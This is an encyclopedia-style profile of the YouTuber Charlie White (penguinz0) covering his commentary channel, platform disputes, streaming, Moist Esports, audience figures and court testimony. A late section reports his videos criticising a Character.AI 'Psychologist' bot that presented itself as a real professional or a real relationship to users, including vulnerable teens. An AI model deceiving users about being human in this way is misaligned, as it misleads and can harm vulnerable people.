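# Charlie White (penguinz0, MoistCr1TiKaL): career and audience

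## The penguinz0 channel: from gameplay videos to commentary

Charles "Charlie" White Jr., born in Tampa, Florida, on August 2, 1994, is an American YouTuber and streamer who talks about internet culture, games and news in a deadpan voice. His main YouTube channel, open since May 2007, is penguinz0. He took the name Cr1TiKaL as its narrator and lengthened it to MoistCr1TiKaL on Twitter and the live-streaming site Twitch. Reporters use all three names for him. The channel had about 18.2 million subscribers in July 2026, and its subjects have ranged from browser games to AI chatbots, which he covered in two 2024 videos.

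A YouTube channel's subscriber count can differ widely from the views on its videos, because the accounts that follow a channel may not watch every video, and each counted playback is a view, even when the same person watches again. White marked his millionth subscriber in September 2014 with a video that drew about 530,000 views, according to *Cr1TiKaL*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. One of his gameplay videos from 2010 had drawn 8 million.

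White is now known mostly for commentary videos, in which a creator speaks to the camera about a recent event, dispute or product, often showing clips of it. His channel started with a different kind of video that gamers also call "commentary", a recording of a game with the player's voice laid over it.

### Gameplay videos

White began posting videos in 2006 on earlier channels, where he talked about anime and edited anime and game footage into music videos. He created penguinz0 on May 7, 2007. Its first upload, on August 5 of that year, showed a glitch in the shooter *Gears of War* and drew about 200,000 views, according to Know Your Meme. In the gameplay videos that followed, White talked over the game in a monotone and swore heavily. He ended the titles with "Gameplay and Commentary", and in the descriptions he called one thing after another the greatest of all time. Much of the humor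 came from the contrast between this unvarying praise and his flat voice.

His two most popular videos of those years featured games that go wrong in funny ways on their own, which suited his deadpan narration. In *QWOP*, which he posted in December 2010, the player controls a sprinter's thighs and calves with four separate keys, and the sprinter mostly falls over. In *Façade*, from April 2011, the player types lines of dialogue to a quarrelling couple, who often misunderstand them. The *Façade* video had 3.9 million views when Know Your Meme's editors checked. Together the two videos made up less than 5% of the channel's total at the time, which was more than 270 million views, so most of the views came from his broad back catalogue.

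According to Wikipedia's *Cr1TiKaL*, the channel reached 100,000 subscribers in 2011, within about a year of the *QWOP* video. It reached one million in 2014, while White was a student at the University of Tampa. He graduated in 2016 with a degree in human sciences.

For most of this period viewers knew White only by his voice and manner, because he didn't show his face. In June 2013 an animator who works as SpeedoSausage drew him as a man in a red hooded jacket that hid most of his face. The animation got 1.8 million views, more than most of White's own uploads that Know Your Meme lists. White gave his first name in a short video in September 2015. A month later he posted his Snapchat username in a comment under one of his game videos, and people who followed him there could see what he looked like. He also had a small voice role in the strategy game *Tropico 5* in 2014, and other game roles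 followed.

### The turn to internet disputes

In early 2015 White began talking about subjects other than games, including quarrels between YouTubers. He had already made an angry video about YouTube's comment section in 2013, and he kept making game videos afterwards. A Bangladeshi newspaper covered one on *Ark: Survival Evolved* in 2015, and Kotaku, a games news site, covered another in 2017 that showed how ugly a character players could create in *Mass Effect: Andromeda*.

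Any growth that commentary brought to White's audience took years to appear. The channel went from one million subscribers in September 2014 to about 1.3 million in January 2016, gaining some 19,000 a month. It then gained about 27,000 a month to reach two million by March 2018. That was faster, but the earlier period already included most of 2015, and the steep climb came only after 2018.

### The commentary format

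Most of the subjects White picks are already getting attention, such as a rule change at YouTube or Twitch, a fight between creators, or a viral clip. Each comes with a video, post or announcement that he can show on screen, and many viewers arrive with a partly formed opinion. The subjects don't have to be new or involve a dispute. The clip that got him into trouble with YouTube in 2020 was six years old, and in May 2018 the Press Association, a British news agency, interviewed him about filling a hallway with 5,400 plastic balls for his dog.

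The production is as plain as it was in the gameplay years. White sits in front of a camera in a white shirt and talks in the same monotone. His long hair has earned him the nickname "Internet Jesus". The gameplay videos had long, formulaic titles, but the commentary videos have titles of two or three words, such as "My Past", "Goodbye Twitch" or "He's A Cheater". These give little indication of a video's subject, though subscribers who know his voice can guess its tone.

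White uploads nearly every day, which is possible because his videos are simple to make. He talks to one camera about footage somebody else has already shot, with no location to book or guest to wait for. Because his next upload is never more than a day or so away, he can cover a story soon after it breaks. A creator who spends three weeks on a video has to consider whether the subject will still matter by the time it comes out, but White hardly has to, and he loses only an afternoon if a subject turns out dull.

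Making videos quickly leaves little time for checking, and a channel that relies on other people's clips is exposed to platform rules on copyright and on violent or upsetting footage.

### React World, January 2016

The dispute over "React World" is a good example because its dates are on record. Benny and Rafi Fine, the Fine Brothers, produced popular series in which they filmed children, teenagers or old people watching viral videos. They applied in 2015 for trademarks on "Kids React", "Adults React", "Celebrities React" and the word "react" itself, according to the BBC's *Fine Brothers spark fury with YouTube trademark attempt*. On January 26, 2016, they announced React World, which would let other video-makers license the title, graphics and music for a share of advertising revenue, with no upfront fee.

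On Thursday, January 28, the announcement reached the front page of Reddit's video section, where the thread gathered 6,400 comments within four days. White posted his video the same day, two days after the announcement. According to Know Your Meme's *Finebros*, the video attacked the plan as an overreaching attempt to copyright reaction videos. Another well-known YouTuber, Boogie2988, followed on January 29.

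The charge was legally imprecise. The brothers had applied for trademarks, which cover a name or sign under which somebody trades, whereas a copyright covers a particular work. They replied on Facebook that nobody can copyright reaction videos in general. But the underlying worry had some basis. Many people already made such videos with "react" in the title, as the BBC pointed out, and the brothers had a history of getting other people's videos taken down, which they in effect admitted when they later promised to release all their past takedowns. Tubefilter's *The Fine Bros Are At War With The Internet* (2016), from a trade news site for online video, attributed the survival of the reaction format to fair use, the American doctrine that lets people quote copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism. White had a stake in the issue too, because commentary videos depend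 on fair use just as much.

The brothers tried to explain themselves in a second video on January 31, and lost more than 115,000 subscribers that day. Know Your Meme says they lost over 100,000 on every day from January 26 to February 1, but that rate is very unlikely to have held before the backlash began. On the evening of February 1 they published an apology, gave up the trademark on "react" and ended the programme. The affair had lasted six days, so a video that took two weeks to make would have come out after the plan was dropped.

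White was probably not responsible for much of this. The Guardian included his video in its report of February 1, but Tubefilter's article of the same day named several prominent critics without mentioning him, and recommended Boogie2988's video above the rest. White was an early critic among many, a large share of whom had gathered on Reddit.

### Disputes with YouTube over its rules

YouTube itself has been one of White's steadiest subjects, and several times his own channel was part of the story.

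The first case predates his turn to commentary. On November 6, 2013, YouTube began moving its comments to Google+, its parent company's social network, so commenters needed a presence there. The stated aim was better comments. Scientific American's *YouTube gets the yuck out in comments cleanup* reported that the system would show the most relevant comments first instead of the newest, and give uploaders more moderation tools. Tubefilter (2013) saw a second purpose in the change, calling it an "ingenious" way to get more people onto Google+.

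Within days, a petition against YouTube's new comment system had 88,000 signatures, and YouTube's video introducing it had 38,000 dislikes. On November 11, five days after the change, Tubefilter's *Creators, 88,000 Users Speak Out Against New YouTube Comments* (2013) quoted a thoughtful blog post by the YouTuber Hank Green on why people grow attached to their accounts, then sent readers to White for a "more vitriolic take", with a warning about the language. White was still narrating gameplay videos, but a trade reporter was already citing his opinion of the platform.

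At the end of August 2016, Philip DeFranco, who ran a large news channel, told his viewers that YouTube had marked a dozen of his videos as unfriendly to advertisers. The videos stayed up but could no longer earn advertising revenue, which DeFranco described as censorship under another name. Other creators found the same notices on their videos and concluded that YouTube had tightened its rules. In Kotaku's *YouTubers Are Freaking Out About Money and 'Censorship'*, a YouTube spokesperson said that the policy had not changed and that the company had only improved how it notified creators and let them appeal. Engadget's *YouTubers call out ad guidelines as a form of censorship* (2016) also traced the uproar to the new notices. If that is right, some creators had been losing revenue for a while without realising it.

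White's channel was an obvious candidate for such notices. The guidelines counted swearing and controversial subjects as unfriendly to advertisers, and his videos contained a lot of both. But the guidelines made an exception for videos whose context was newsworthy or comic and whose maker meant to inform or entertain, which might describe nearly all his videos. Creators in his position could not tell in advance whether YouTube would apply the rule or the exception. Creators made complaints of this kind for almost three years.

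In January 2018 YouTube went further and removed one of White's videos. Logan Paul, then one of the biggest names on the site, had posted a vlog that showed the body of an apparent suicide victim. YouTube gave Paul a strike, its formal penalty for breaking its content rules. Some days later it dropped his channels from its premium advertising tier and put his film and series projects on hold, Tubefilter (2018) reported. Polygon, a games and culture site, had already reported on January 4 that YouTube had taken down commentary on the vlog by White, PewDiePie and others several times, although it contained no graphic footage.

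GameRevolution's *YouTube Doesn’t Know How to Handle Logan Paul and its Controversial Creators* printed YouTube's public statement, which dealt with Paul's vlog and did not mention the commentary. YouTube said it prohibited gory material posted "in a shocking, sensational or disrespectful manner" and allowed graphic videos to stay only with suitable educational or documentary information. These rules don't explain why YouTube would remove a video of a man talking about the vlog without showing the body. An automatic filter or a hurried reviewer might account for the removal, but that is a guess.

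The best-documented case came on August 24, 2020, when White posted a video about a 2014 Russian dashcam clip. In the clip, a driver storms up to a van, and four people in cartoon costumes, including SpongeBob SquarePants and Mickey Mouse, climb out and beat him. YouTube removed White's video and gave the channel a strike for "graphic content with intent to shock". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* explains that a strike temporarily restricts what a channel can upload, and that enough strikes can close it permanently. Even a temporary restriction is a problem for White because he posts nearly every day.

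White appealed, but YouTube said it had reviewed the decision and would keep it. In a September 1 video reported by Tubefilter (2020), he argued that the fight was a staged stunt and that none of the punches connected. He thought any person would see this in a single viewing, so he doubted that a person had made the decision. That could explain the first removal at most, since YouTube said it had reviewed the decision. He had also asked YouTube executives he knew through a management company he co-owned, an option most creators don't have. He said that none of them agreed with the strike and none could reach the team responsible for it.

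White also argued that YouTube enforced its rules inconsistently. Mark Fischbach, who posts as Markiplier and had 26.7 million subscribers to White's 5.8 million, had shown the same clip in 2016 without any penalty. Fischbach publicly backed White, and YouTube then gave Fischbach a strike too.

The two men asked their viewers to post under the hashtag #AnswerUsYouTube, which trended overnight, and on September 2 YouTube restored both videos and withdrew both strikes. "We're not going to die on this hill," YouTube told White on Twitter. In the same message, quoted by Dexerto, it called the strikes an over-enforcement of policy, especially given the "added context/commentary" that White had pointed to from the start. This mattered for a commentary channel because YouTube had accepted that talk around a clip can change the clip's purpose, a point that had gone unrecognised in January 2018. However,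 it did so in a single Twitter post, and Tubefilter noted that YouTube did not respond to the men's other concerns.

After a formal appeal and private access to executives had both failed, a day of public pressure from two very large audiences got YouTube to act. Techdirt asked how a creator without such an audience is supposed to get the same second look at a mistaken strike. By then, the size of White's audience was a form of protection, and his complaint about YouTube had made news well beyond his own channel.

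### The Streamy award and the gaming channel

In 2023 White won the commentary prize at the Streamy Awards, which honour online video. A decade earlier, he had used "commentary" in his video titles to mean talking over a game.

In February 2025 White jokingly announced that he was retiring and handing the channel to the singer T-Pain, with whom he had worked before. T-Pain stood in for one video, after which White explained that the retirement was a joke. On June 10, 2025, White opened a separate channel, MoistCr1TiKaL Gaming, for playthroughs and livestreams of games.

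## Live streaming, Moist Esports and other businesses

White spent much of his working day live streaming while he was building the commentary channel. Live streams often last several hours, and viewers type messages into a chat that the streamer can read and answer. On Twitch, viewers can also buy a monthly subscription to a channel or send a donation, and the site runs adverts during the stream. White asked his viewers not to "waste your money subbing to me on Twitch" and, according to the esports news site Win.gg, he would have removed the subscription option if Twitch had made that easy.

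A stream can keep earning money after it ends if people watch the recording. In a video in late 2024, White gave the earnings of his best streams on Twitch and YouTube. The Twitch stream, in which he watched his own esports team win a tournament, peaked at 75,000 live viewers, according to Dexerto's *Moistcr1tikal reveals massive gap in Twitch vs YouTube streaming earnings*. It earned $11,700. The YouTube stream, of the role-playing game *Starfield*, earned $84,000, of which only $1,600 came in while he was live and the rest came from the recording, Tubefilter reported. Twitch paid him about seven times as much for the live broadcast, but YouTube paid far more in total because the stream joined his back catalogue. These were his best results on each site, so they are a poor guide to what he earns from a typical stream.

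Richman (2023), in *MoistCr1TiKaL has Twitch contract terminated*, wrote that a lot of the content in White's YouTube videos came from his Twitch streams. A stream of several hours usually contains a few minutes that make sense on their own, and a separate YouTube channel, Moist Charlie Clips, carries such excerpts. A new commentary video also gives White and his chat something to talk about on the next stream.

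### From Justin.tv to Twitch

White first streamed from late 2009 to early 2010 on Justin.tv, the live-video site that Twitch grew out of. Accounts usually date his Twitch career from 2018, although Win.gg includes some casual streaming in 2017. He began streaming more seriously in 2019 and streamed for about 3,600 hours over the next two years, or almost five hours a day.

Much of his early success on Twitch came from events with other streamers. In February 2020 he launched a $10,000 tournament series for *Super Smash Bros. Ultimate*, a Nintendo fighting game. In March, with much of the world in lockdown, he and the YouTuber Alpharad hosted an online *Smash* tournament on his Twitch channel.

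In June he entered the first PogChamps, a chess tournament for streamers hosted by Chess.com. He beat xQc, one of the biggest streamers on Twitch, in six moves. The clip had more than 1.9 million views by December 24, 2020, making it one of the most-viewed in Twitch's history. The game was short enough to fit in a clip, and people could see that one player had lost very quickly without following the tournament or knowing much chess. White later won the consolation bracket, for players who hadn't qualified for the main one.

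That autumn he joined the craze for *Among Us*, in which a spaceship's crew try to work out which of them is secretly killing the others. Players spend much of the game trading accusations and defending themselves, so it suits good talkers. White played with popular streamers such as Pokimane, Valkyrae, Sykkuno and Disguised Toast, who could each stream the same game to their own audience. In late October he took part in the *Among Us* streams of US Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose first broadcast peaked at more than 430,000 viewers.

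In January 2021, White began hosting *Hivemind*, a Twitch game show, with the streamer Ludwig Ahgren, who later became his business partner. White won Best Variety Streamer, an award for streamers who move between games and other activities instead of specialising, at the Streamer Awards for 2021.

### Leaving the Twitch contract

On August 14, 2023, White posted a video called "Goodbye Twitch". He had ended an exclusive contract that had kept him from streaming on other sites, but he could still use Twitch. Richman mistakenly took the video to mean that he was no longer streaming there. The contract still had "a lot of time" to run, White said in remarks quoted in ComicBook.com's *MoistCr1TiKal Has “Amicably” Left His Twitch Contract, Debuts First YouTube Stream*, and Twitch had agreed to let him go.

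White had been unhappy with his Twitch contract for months. Earlier in 2023 he had said he would stream on several sites once it ran out, because Twitch was taking half of streamers' subscription revenue. According to Sportskeeda's *MoistCr1TiKaL plans to "multi-stream" once his Twitch contract runs out*, streamers could keep up to 70% on YouTube and 95% on Kick, a newer rival. In June, Twitch announced tighter rules on sponsored content. Dot Esports' *MoistCr1TiKaL is trying to break Twitch deal early* reported that White responded by saying he was "doing his best" to get out early. He was most upset about losing watch parties, in which a streamer and the audience watch an event together. Twitch dropped the sponsorship rules after an outcry, but he still wanted to leave.

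In "Goodbye Twitch", White gave several reasons for ending his exclusive contract. According to Tubefilter's *Moist Cr1TiKaL terminates Twitch contract* (2023), the main one was that he wanted to try larger creative projects on YouTube, including matches from his Moist Wrestling League and a *Dungeons & Dragons* series. He also said that exclusivity made it hard to support his esports company without making viewers pay for it. Hassall, in *MoistCr1TiKaL ends exclusivity with Twitch*, gave more weight to White's complaint that people shouldn't face adverts and paywalls when watching someone play a game. YouTube runs adverts too, so that complaint explains his irritation with Twitch better than his move.

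White moved his streams to YouTube, on the same channel as his commentary videos. The first was an attempted speedrun (finishing a game as fast as possible) of *Star Wars Jedi: Survivor*. Ahgren had moved to YouTube in 2021 under an exclusive contract, but White did not have one. The *Dungeons & Dragons* series, *Skill Check*, also began in 2023.

### The return to Twitch

Two months later, in October 2023, Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, announced at the company's convention in Las Vegas that streamers could broadcast on Twitch and other sites at the same time, a practice called simulcasting. Twitch had banned most simulcasting only that June. White called the reversal a "game-changer" and compared himself to a passenger on the first manned flight, according to Dot Esports' *MoistCr1TiKaL calls major announcement made at TwitchCon a ‘game-changer’*. Streamers still could not, for instance,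 direct their Twitch viewers to another site or show a combined chat on screen.

White was streaming on Twitch again in 2024, most likely because the rule change let him do so without giving up YouTube. He also preferred Twitch's chat, which he found "much more interactive", though he thought YouTube gave viewers a smoother picture. Other streamers were also moving from YouTube back to Twitch. Fortune (2023) reported that several had seen their live audiences shrink after they switched to YouTube. YouTube was still the larger site for live video overall, with 15.2 billion hours watched in the second quarter of 2024 compared with Twitch's 4.8 billion, according to Tubefilter's *Some big streamers are leaving YouTube for Twitch*.

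White didn't go back to his old streaming hours. Later in 2024, after about three weeks without a stream, he told viewers that he had not retired but was now a "part-time streamer" who might not go live even once a week. Sportskeeda's *Not going to be streaming nearly as often* reports that he compared himself to the novelist George R. R. Martin, who is known for keeping readers waiting. His next planned stream was a watch party for his esports team, which was playing in Germany.

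White won his largest award after he had cut back. He was named Content Creator of the Year on December 11, 2025, at The Game Awards, the video game industry's best-known prize ceremony. The other nominees were Caedrel, Kai Cenat, Sakura Miko and The Burnt Peanut. A jury of more than 150 media and creator outlets picked the nominees (Crecente, 2025, *Clair Obscur takes home 9 Game Awards including Game of the Year*).

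### Moist Esports

An esports organisation signs and pays players to compete in video games under its name. White announced his, Moist Esports, on August 11, 2021, together with its first player, Kolawole "Kola" Aideyan, who competed in *Super Smash Bros. Ultimate*. Kola got a place at Smash Ultimate Summit 3, a tournament that filled its last places by public vote. According to the *Team:Moist Esports* entry in SmashWiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, White had at first meant only to fund Kola's campaign for that place.

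By the end of September 2021 the company had signed more *Smash* players and entered three other games, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* (an older game in the series with its own tournaments) and the fighting games *Guilty Gear Strive* and *Brawlhalla*. Fighting games are a cheap way to start because players compete alone, so an organisation can sign one person at a time. The company moved into team games in 2022, adding *Rocket League*, a form of football played with cars, in May and the shooter *Apex Legends* in September. It later added *Street Fighter 6*.

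Moist Esports had its biggest win in *Rocket League*. White signed three players from Team Queso on May 5, 2022, and on July 3 they won the Spring Major in London, one of the season's main international tournaments. He watched the win during his best-paid Twitch stream. At the world championship later that year, the team lost 4–3 to FURIA Esports in the quarter-finals.

White's audience could help the company directly. In September 2022 the game *Omega Strikers* ran a contest in which creators' followers played for the creators' teams. The prize was 3% of the game's net revenue from its first season. In a video, White asked his 11 million subscribers to join Team Moist and told them that Moist Esports was losing money. Team Moist finished first with more than 2 million wins.

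Ahgren joined as a co-owner on January 25, 2023, along with Nick Allen, and led the company into *Valorant*, a team shooter. They bought an existing team in February and renamed it Moist Moguls. Ahgren said entry cost roughly "$500,000 of Charlie's money", according to Insider Gaming's *Shopify Rebellion Merges With Ludwig and Cr1TiKaL’s Esports Organization*. In April they signed Zain Naghmi, then the world's top *Melee* player. The *Valorant* team was too expensive to run alone, or at least made more sense to share. In September Moist merged it with the team of Shopify Rebellion, a Canadian organisation owned by the e-commerce company Shopify, and the joint team played as Moist x Shopify.

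### Visa trouble and the merger

The United States twice refused entry to two Australian players on the *Apex Legends* team, Matthew "Emtee" Trengrove and Ben "Wxltzy" Walton, before the first part of the 2024 season. They competed from Canada instead, using facilities lent by Shopify Rebellion. Moist had offered the team's official ranking, fourth in North America, as evidence of its standing. By White's account, the immigration officer found this insufficient. The officer also could not determine that a senior manager at Electronic Arts, the game's publisher, counted as an official of a governing body in esports.

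On April 12, 2024, White announced in a video that Moist and the team would separate. Later that day he told a live audience that he would look into suing the immigration service, and a clip of the remarks appeared on Moist Charlie Clips. In May he said he was going ahead with the suit. The players continued under the name "Not Moist".

According to SmashWiki, White and his lawyers came to suspect that the company's name was a major reason for the refusals. An official unfamiliar with esports might well have doubts about an employer called Moist. But the objections White had described in public were about rankings and credentials, which would have applied to a team with any name.

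White said in August 2023 that all his streaming income went into Moist Esports, and he called the industry "an absolute bonfire for money" in which organisations lost money until they closed. At the time of the merger, he said the company had lost about $4.2 million over four years, according to Tubefilter's *Ludwig, Moist Cr1TiKaL become co-owners of Shopify’s esports org*. He described esports as a worse investment than "Hawk Tuah coin", a celebrity cryptocurrency that had collapsed a month earlier.

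On January 17, 2025, Moist Esports merged into Shopify Rebellion, and White and Ahgren became co-owners of the combined organisation. White cited running costs and the visa trouble as his reasons, and said he was staying in esports "for the love of the game". The size of the losses makes that more believable. Jeremy Steeves, who runs Shopify Rebellion, argued in its announcement that the combined organisation could field more and stronger teams and last longer. The merger gave Moist's owners a stake in teams for *League of Legends* and *Dota 2*, two of the largest esports, which Moist had never entered. Sharing staff and facilities should lower costs, but it does little to change the fact that teams cost more than they earn.

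Reports differed on which teams moved. Insider Gaming wrote that all of Moist's divisions would compete as Shopify Rebellion, while Goyal, writing for the news site Sheep Esports, said that the new organisation would keep only some of Moist's games. The best guide is Shopify Rebellion's own list, which named four: *Apex Legends*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, *Super Smash Bros. Ultimate* and *Street Fighter 6*. Moist had released its last *Rocket League* players in July 2024, and its *Valorant* team was already a joint one, which helps to explain why neither game was on the list. The *Apex* players who moved were a new group signed in September 2024, including Trengrove.

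### Podcasts, companies and creative work

White co-hosted *The Official Podcast* from December 2016 to 2024, and it ran to more than 500 episodes. In 2023 he added a second show, *The Red Thread*. He announced on July 31, 2024, that he was stepping away from both to spend less time on the internet. He also cut back his streaming that summer.

In 2019, White and Matt Philips founded Double Helix Media to manage other creators. It became Human Media Group through a merger and reportedly had 150 creators by April 2022. Another merger that August produced Mana Talent Agency, which White co-owns with the YouTubers JimmyHere and Wendigoon, among others. In the same month, he and the gaming organisation One True King launched Starforge Systems, which builds gaming computers. Fans immediately complained that the computers cost too much, and the company soon cut its prices by $100.

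In 2019 White also formed a musical duo, the Gentle Men, with Troy McKubre of the band Solstate, and they released an album in 2021. In July 2021 he announced *GODSLAP*, a series of graphic novels written with Stephanie Phillips and drawn by Ricardo Jaime. He hinted at an animated version that year, but a film was not announced until September 3, 2026. Lyrical Animation is to produce it.

White began taking small voice roles in games with *Tropico 5*. In 2025 he voiced Sonar, also called Victor, in the superhero game *Dispatch*. The game was nominated for best debut independent game at the same ceremony where he won his own award.

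## Audience size and the 2024 AI chatbot videos

White's channel passed 10 million subscribers in 2022. By March 2024 it had just over 14 million subscribers and 9.3 billion views. On October 8, 2024, White told an Australian court that penguinz0 had more than 16 million "viewers", according to the judgment in *Mitchell v Jobst* (Barlow, 2025). White almost certainly meant subscribers, because YouTube doesn't publish a count of a channel's viewers and 16 million fits the subscriber counts before and after.

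White's channel had 17.1 million subscribers and 11.9 billion views on August 9, 2025, according to a snapshot on EncycloReader, a site that republishes encyclopedia articles. By July 2026, it had reached 18.2 million subscribers and 13.5 billion views. The newest subscriber count, from October 8, 2026, is in *MoistCr1TiKaL*, a profile by CreatorDB, which tracks creators for advertisers.

| Date | Subscribers | Total views |
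|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | over 14 million | 9.3 billion |
| October 2024 | over 16 million | no figure |
| August 2025 | 17.1 million | 11.9 billion |
| July 2026 | 18.2 million | 13.5 billion |
| October 2026 | 18.3 million | no figure |

Subscriber growth slowed sharply over this period. The channel gained roughly two million subscribers in the seven months to October 2024, or almost 300,000 a month. It gained about 1.1 million over the next ten months and about the same number over the eleven months after that. The two 2024 counts are approximate, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. CreatorDB showed no growth in the 30 days before October 8, 2026, but this probably means little because YouTube rounds the public count of a channel this large to the nearest 100,000 or so, which can hide a month's gain.

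Monthly views fell much less than the number of new subscribers. The channel added about 153 million views a month between March 2024 and August 2025, and about 145 million a month from then until July 2026. Over the full 28 months it added 4.2 billion, or 150 million a month. A published average of 151.4 million a month is close to this, but it doesn't confirm the calculation because editors have left it unchanged since 2024 while updating the totals beside it.

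White uploaded about 11 videos a week in June 2026, and CreatorDB counted 11.9 a week that October. The June rate is about 48 videos a month and gives a little over 3 million channel views per upload, compared with 2.9 million at the October rate.

This ratio overstates the audience of a typical new video because the 150 million monthly views include views of everything White has posted since 2007. If a third of them went to older videos, for example, the new ones would average about 2 million views each. The actual share is available only in his channel's private statistics. An average also hides how much views vary between videos, and there are fewer viewers than views because some people watch a video more than once.

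White also has about 6 million followers on Twitch, up from 5.7 million in August 2025, and 2.9 million on Instagram. CreatorDB combines his Instagram and YouTube followers for a total of 21.2 million, but this double-counts anyone who follows him on both. It describes his audience as heavily male and keen on PC gaming, but gives no supporting figures, and the text was written partly with AI. It puts his YouTube engagement rate, a measure of how readily viewers respond to videos, at 6.4%, compared with a median of 1.5% for his category.

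### The two videos on Character.AI

On October 22, 2024, two weeks after White gave evidence in court, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son in Florida that February. Character.AI lets users talk with AI chatbots that play characters, many of them made by other users, and her son had used it for months. The 93-page complaint, Garcia (2024), included claims of wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair trade practices.

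Garcia also sued Character.AI's founders and Google, according to Tubefilter's *Chatbot company Character.AI faces lawsuit over 14-year-old’s death*. Google had hired the founders in August 2024 and held a licence to use the company's technology. Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, offered condolences and said the company would add safety features for underage users.

White made two videos about the case, which the entertainment news site We Got This Covered summarised in *Did a ‘Game of Thrones’ AI chatbot cause the death*. In the first, he warned about AI made for companionship and showed his conversation with "Psychologist", a Character.AI chatbot. A user had created the bot in late 2022, and it later passed 200 million interactions. Character.AI's main users were between 16 and 30 years old, and it had 475 bots offering psychological support, according to the AI news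 site The Decoder. Some of White's viewers had probably used one of these bots.

The second video, "I Didn't Think This Would be Controversial", answered objections to the first. White argued that it was "dangerous and irresponsible" to offer a chatbot that tries hard to convince users that it is a real person giving them professional help or a real relationship, because some of them would come to believe it. Judging only from this reply, his critics most likely thought that users know they are talking to software.

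White's complaint was about the conversation that follows a disclaimer. The Decoder reported that the bot's greeting always opens with a warning about its answers, which the critics could have cited. After Garcia sued, Character.AI planned another notice, which began "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person". If the bot presents itself as a human professional after such a notice, users have two contradictory messages, and the more recent one comes from the character they are talking to.

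White's evidence was a single conversation, which could show that the bot was capable of this behavior, but not how often the bot did this or how many users it fooled. The conversation also had no bearing on what caused the boy's death, which was the question in Garcia's lawsuit.

We Got This Covered gave no dates or view counts for the two videos and did not name the first. The channel-wide average of 3 million views per upload does not show how many views either video received.

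### How such a video spreads

A new video from White goes first to his 16 million subscribers. YouTube lists it in their subscription feeds and notifies those who have asked for alerts. If even a small share of subscribers watch, the video has a large audience.

YouTube also recommends videos to people who don't subscribe. It shows suggestions on its home page and next to the current video, based largely on what the viewer and similar viewers have watched before. Someone who had just seen a news report about Character.AI might well have found White's video among the suggestions.

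White made a second video in response to objections to the first, presenting the subject to his subscribers again. Its title, "I Didn't Think This Would be Controversial", doesn't mention AI, so a subscriber with no interest in chatbots could have opened it to find out what the argument was about, then gone back to the first video to judge who was right.

Press coverage brought in people who had not been looking for White. We Got This Covered's article was about the death and the lawsuit, but partway through it mentioned his two videos and quoted the second at length. The lawsuit was newsworthy without him, though, and Tubefilter, which has written about White many times, did not mention him in its report on the case. White was commenting on a story that already had the public's attention, as he usually does.

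### Mitchell v. Jobst

Viewers can also carry a claim from one channel to another in their comments. The Australian case in which White testified is unusually good evidence of this, because a judge examined comments under two of his videos and ruled on where they had come from.

Billy Mitchell, an American known for his records in the arcade games *Donkey Kong* and *Pac-Man*, had sued Karl Jobst, a YouTuber in Queensland with more than a million followers. In a video of May 26, 2021, Jobst had falsely blamed Mitchell for the death of another YouTuber, whom Mitchell had once sued. White testified for Jobst about Mitchell's reputation on October 8, 2024, the sixth day of the hearing. Some accounts wrongly date his testimony to September, when most of the trial took place.

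White had made at least two videos about Mitchell, "He's So Desperate Now" in about November 2023 and "He's A Cheater" in January 2024. The court was interested in the comments under them, where a number of viewers had blamed Mitchell for the death more than two years after Jobst made the claim. Jobst's video had been online for only 15 days, according to *Arcade champion wins lawsuit against YouTube creator*, a report from the Australian news agency AAP.

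Australian defamation law calls this the "grapevine effect". People who hear a damaging statement repeat it to others, who repeat it in turn, and the harm spreads well beyond the original audience. A court needs some evidence that this has happened before it can take the effect into account when setting damages.

Jobst's barrister argued that some of the commenters had picked up the claim from Mitchell himself, because they used a word for Mitchell that he had used in a reply video and Jobst had not. Mitchell had posted the video in June 2021, replaying Jobst's words to deny them, and it was still online.

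Barlow rejected this. Viewers had used similar language on the day Jobst's video came out, before Mitchell replied. Jobst's video had also reached a far larger audience, with about 520,000 unique views by June 4, 2021. Barlow concluded that the later comments stemmed from Jobst's video and that, together with the earlier ones, they were "clear evidence" of the grapevine effect.

Barlow found that White's viewers repeated the claim, but he did not find that White had done so. He wrote that most of the comments under "He's So Desperate Now" were irrelevant, and he quoted fewer than twenty from the two videos combined. These comments show that a claim can survive for years among people who watch related channels, but they don't show that much of White's audience adopted it. White's argument about chatbots could have spread in the same way, though this case is no evidence that it did.

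Judge Barlow was also wary of White as a witness, because White had a very low opinion of Mitchell and was prepared to exaggerate about him, at least in videos. Barlow would not accept White's account of Mitchell's reputation without support from reliable sources. Exaggeration is part of White's comic style, and viewers who know him can allow for it.

On April 1, 2025, Barlow ruled for Mitchell and awarded him A$300,000 in general damages, A$50,000 in aggravated damages for Jobst's conduct, and about A$40,000 in interest. He also ordered Jobst to pay Mitchell's legal costs, unless either side sought a different order. The award was for the false claim about the death and did not overturn the earlier findings against Mitchell's *Donkey Kong* scores, the subject of "He's A Cheater." White was never a party to the case.

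The next year, Jobst, who had gone bankrupt after the judgment, sued Mitchell for defamation in a federal court in Florida. In his *Amended complaint* (2026), he objected to Mitchell's post about Jobst's conduct around the bankruptcy. Mitchell asked the court to dismiss the case in his June *Defendant's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

### The AI-generated introduction

White returned to the subject of AI on June 15, 2025, with a video called "Are We Completely Cooked". It opened with what looked like White in a chair, complaining about something stupid he had seen. About two minutes in, he revealed that the first 15 seconds were AI-generated. A Reddit user had made the clip, including its script, picture and voice, according to *YouTuber Cr1tikal Fools Viewers to Show How Good AI Video Has Become*, an article on the photography news site PetaPixel.

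PetaPixel reported that many regular viewers had been fooled, but gave no figures. White had made the fake harder to spot by cropping out a watermark and zooming in to hide the hands, which would have given it away. He pointed out that the mouth still looked slightly wrong, but doubted that most people would watch closely enough to notice.

White's usual format probably helped too. He sits still and talks in a monotone, so an AI model has little movement or expression to get wrong, and his daily uploads provide plenty of footage to copy. White said that a similar clip of him made eight months earlier, around the time of the chatbot videos, was terrible.
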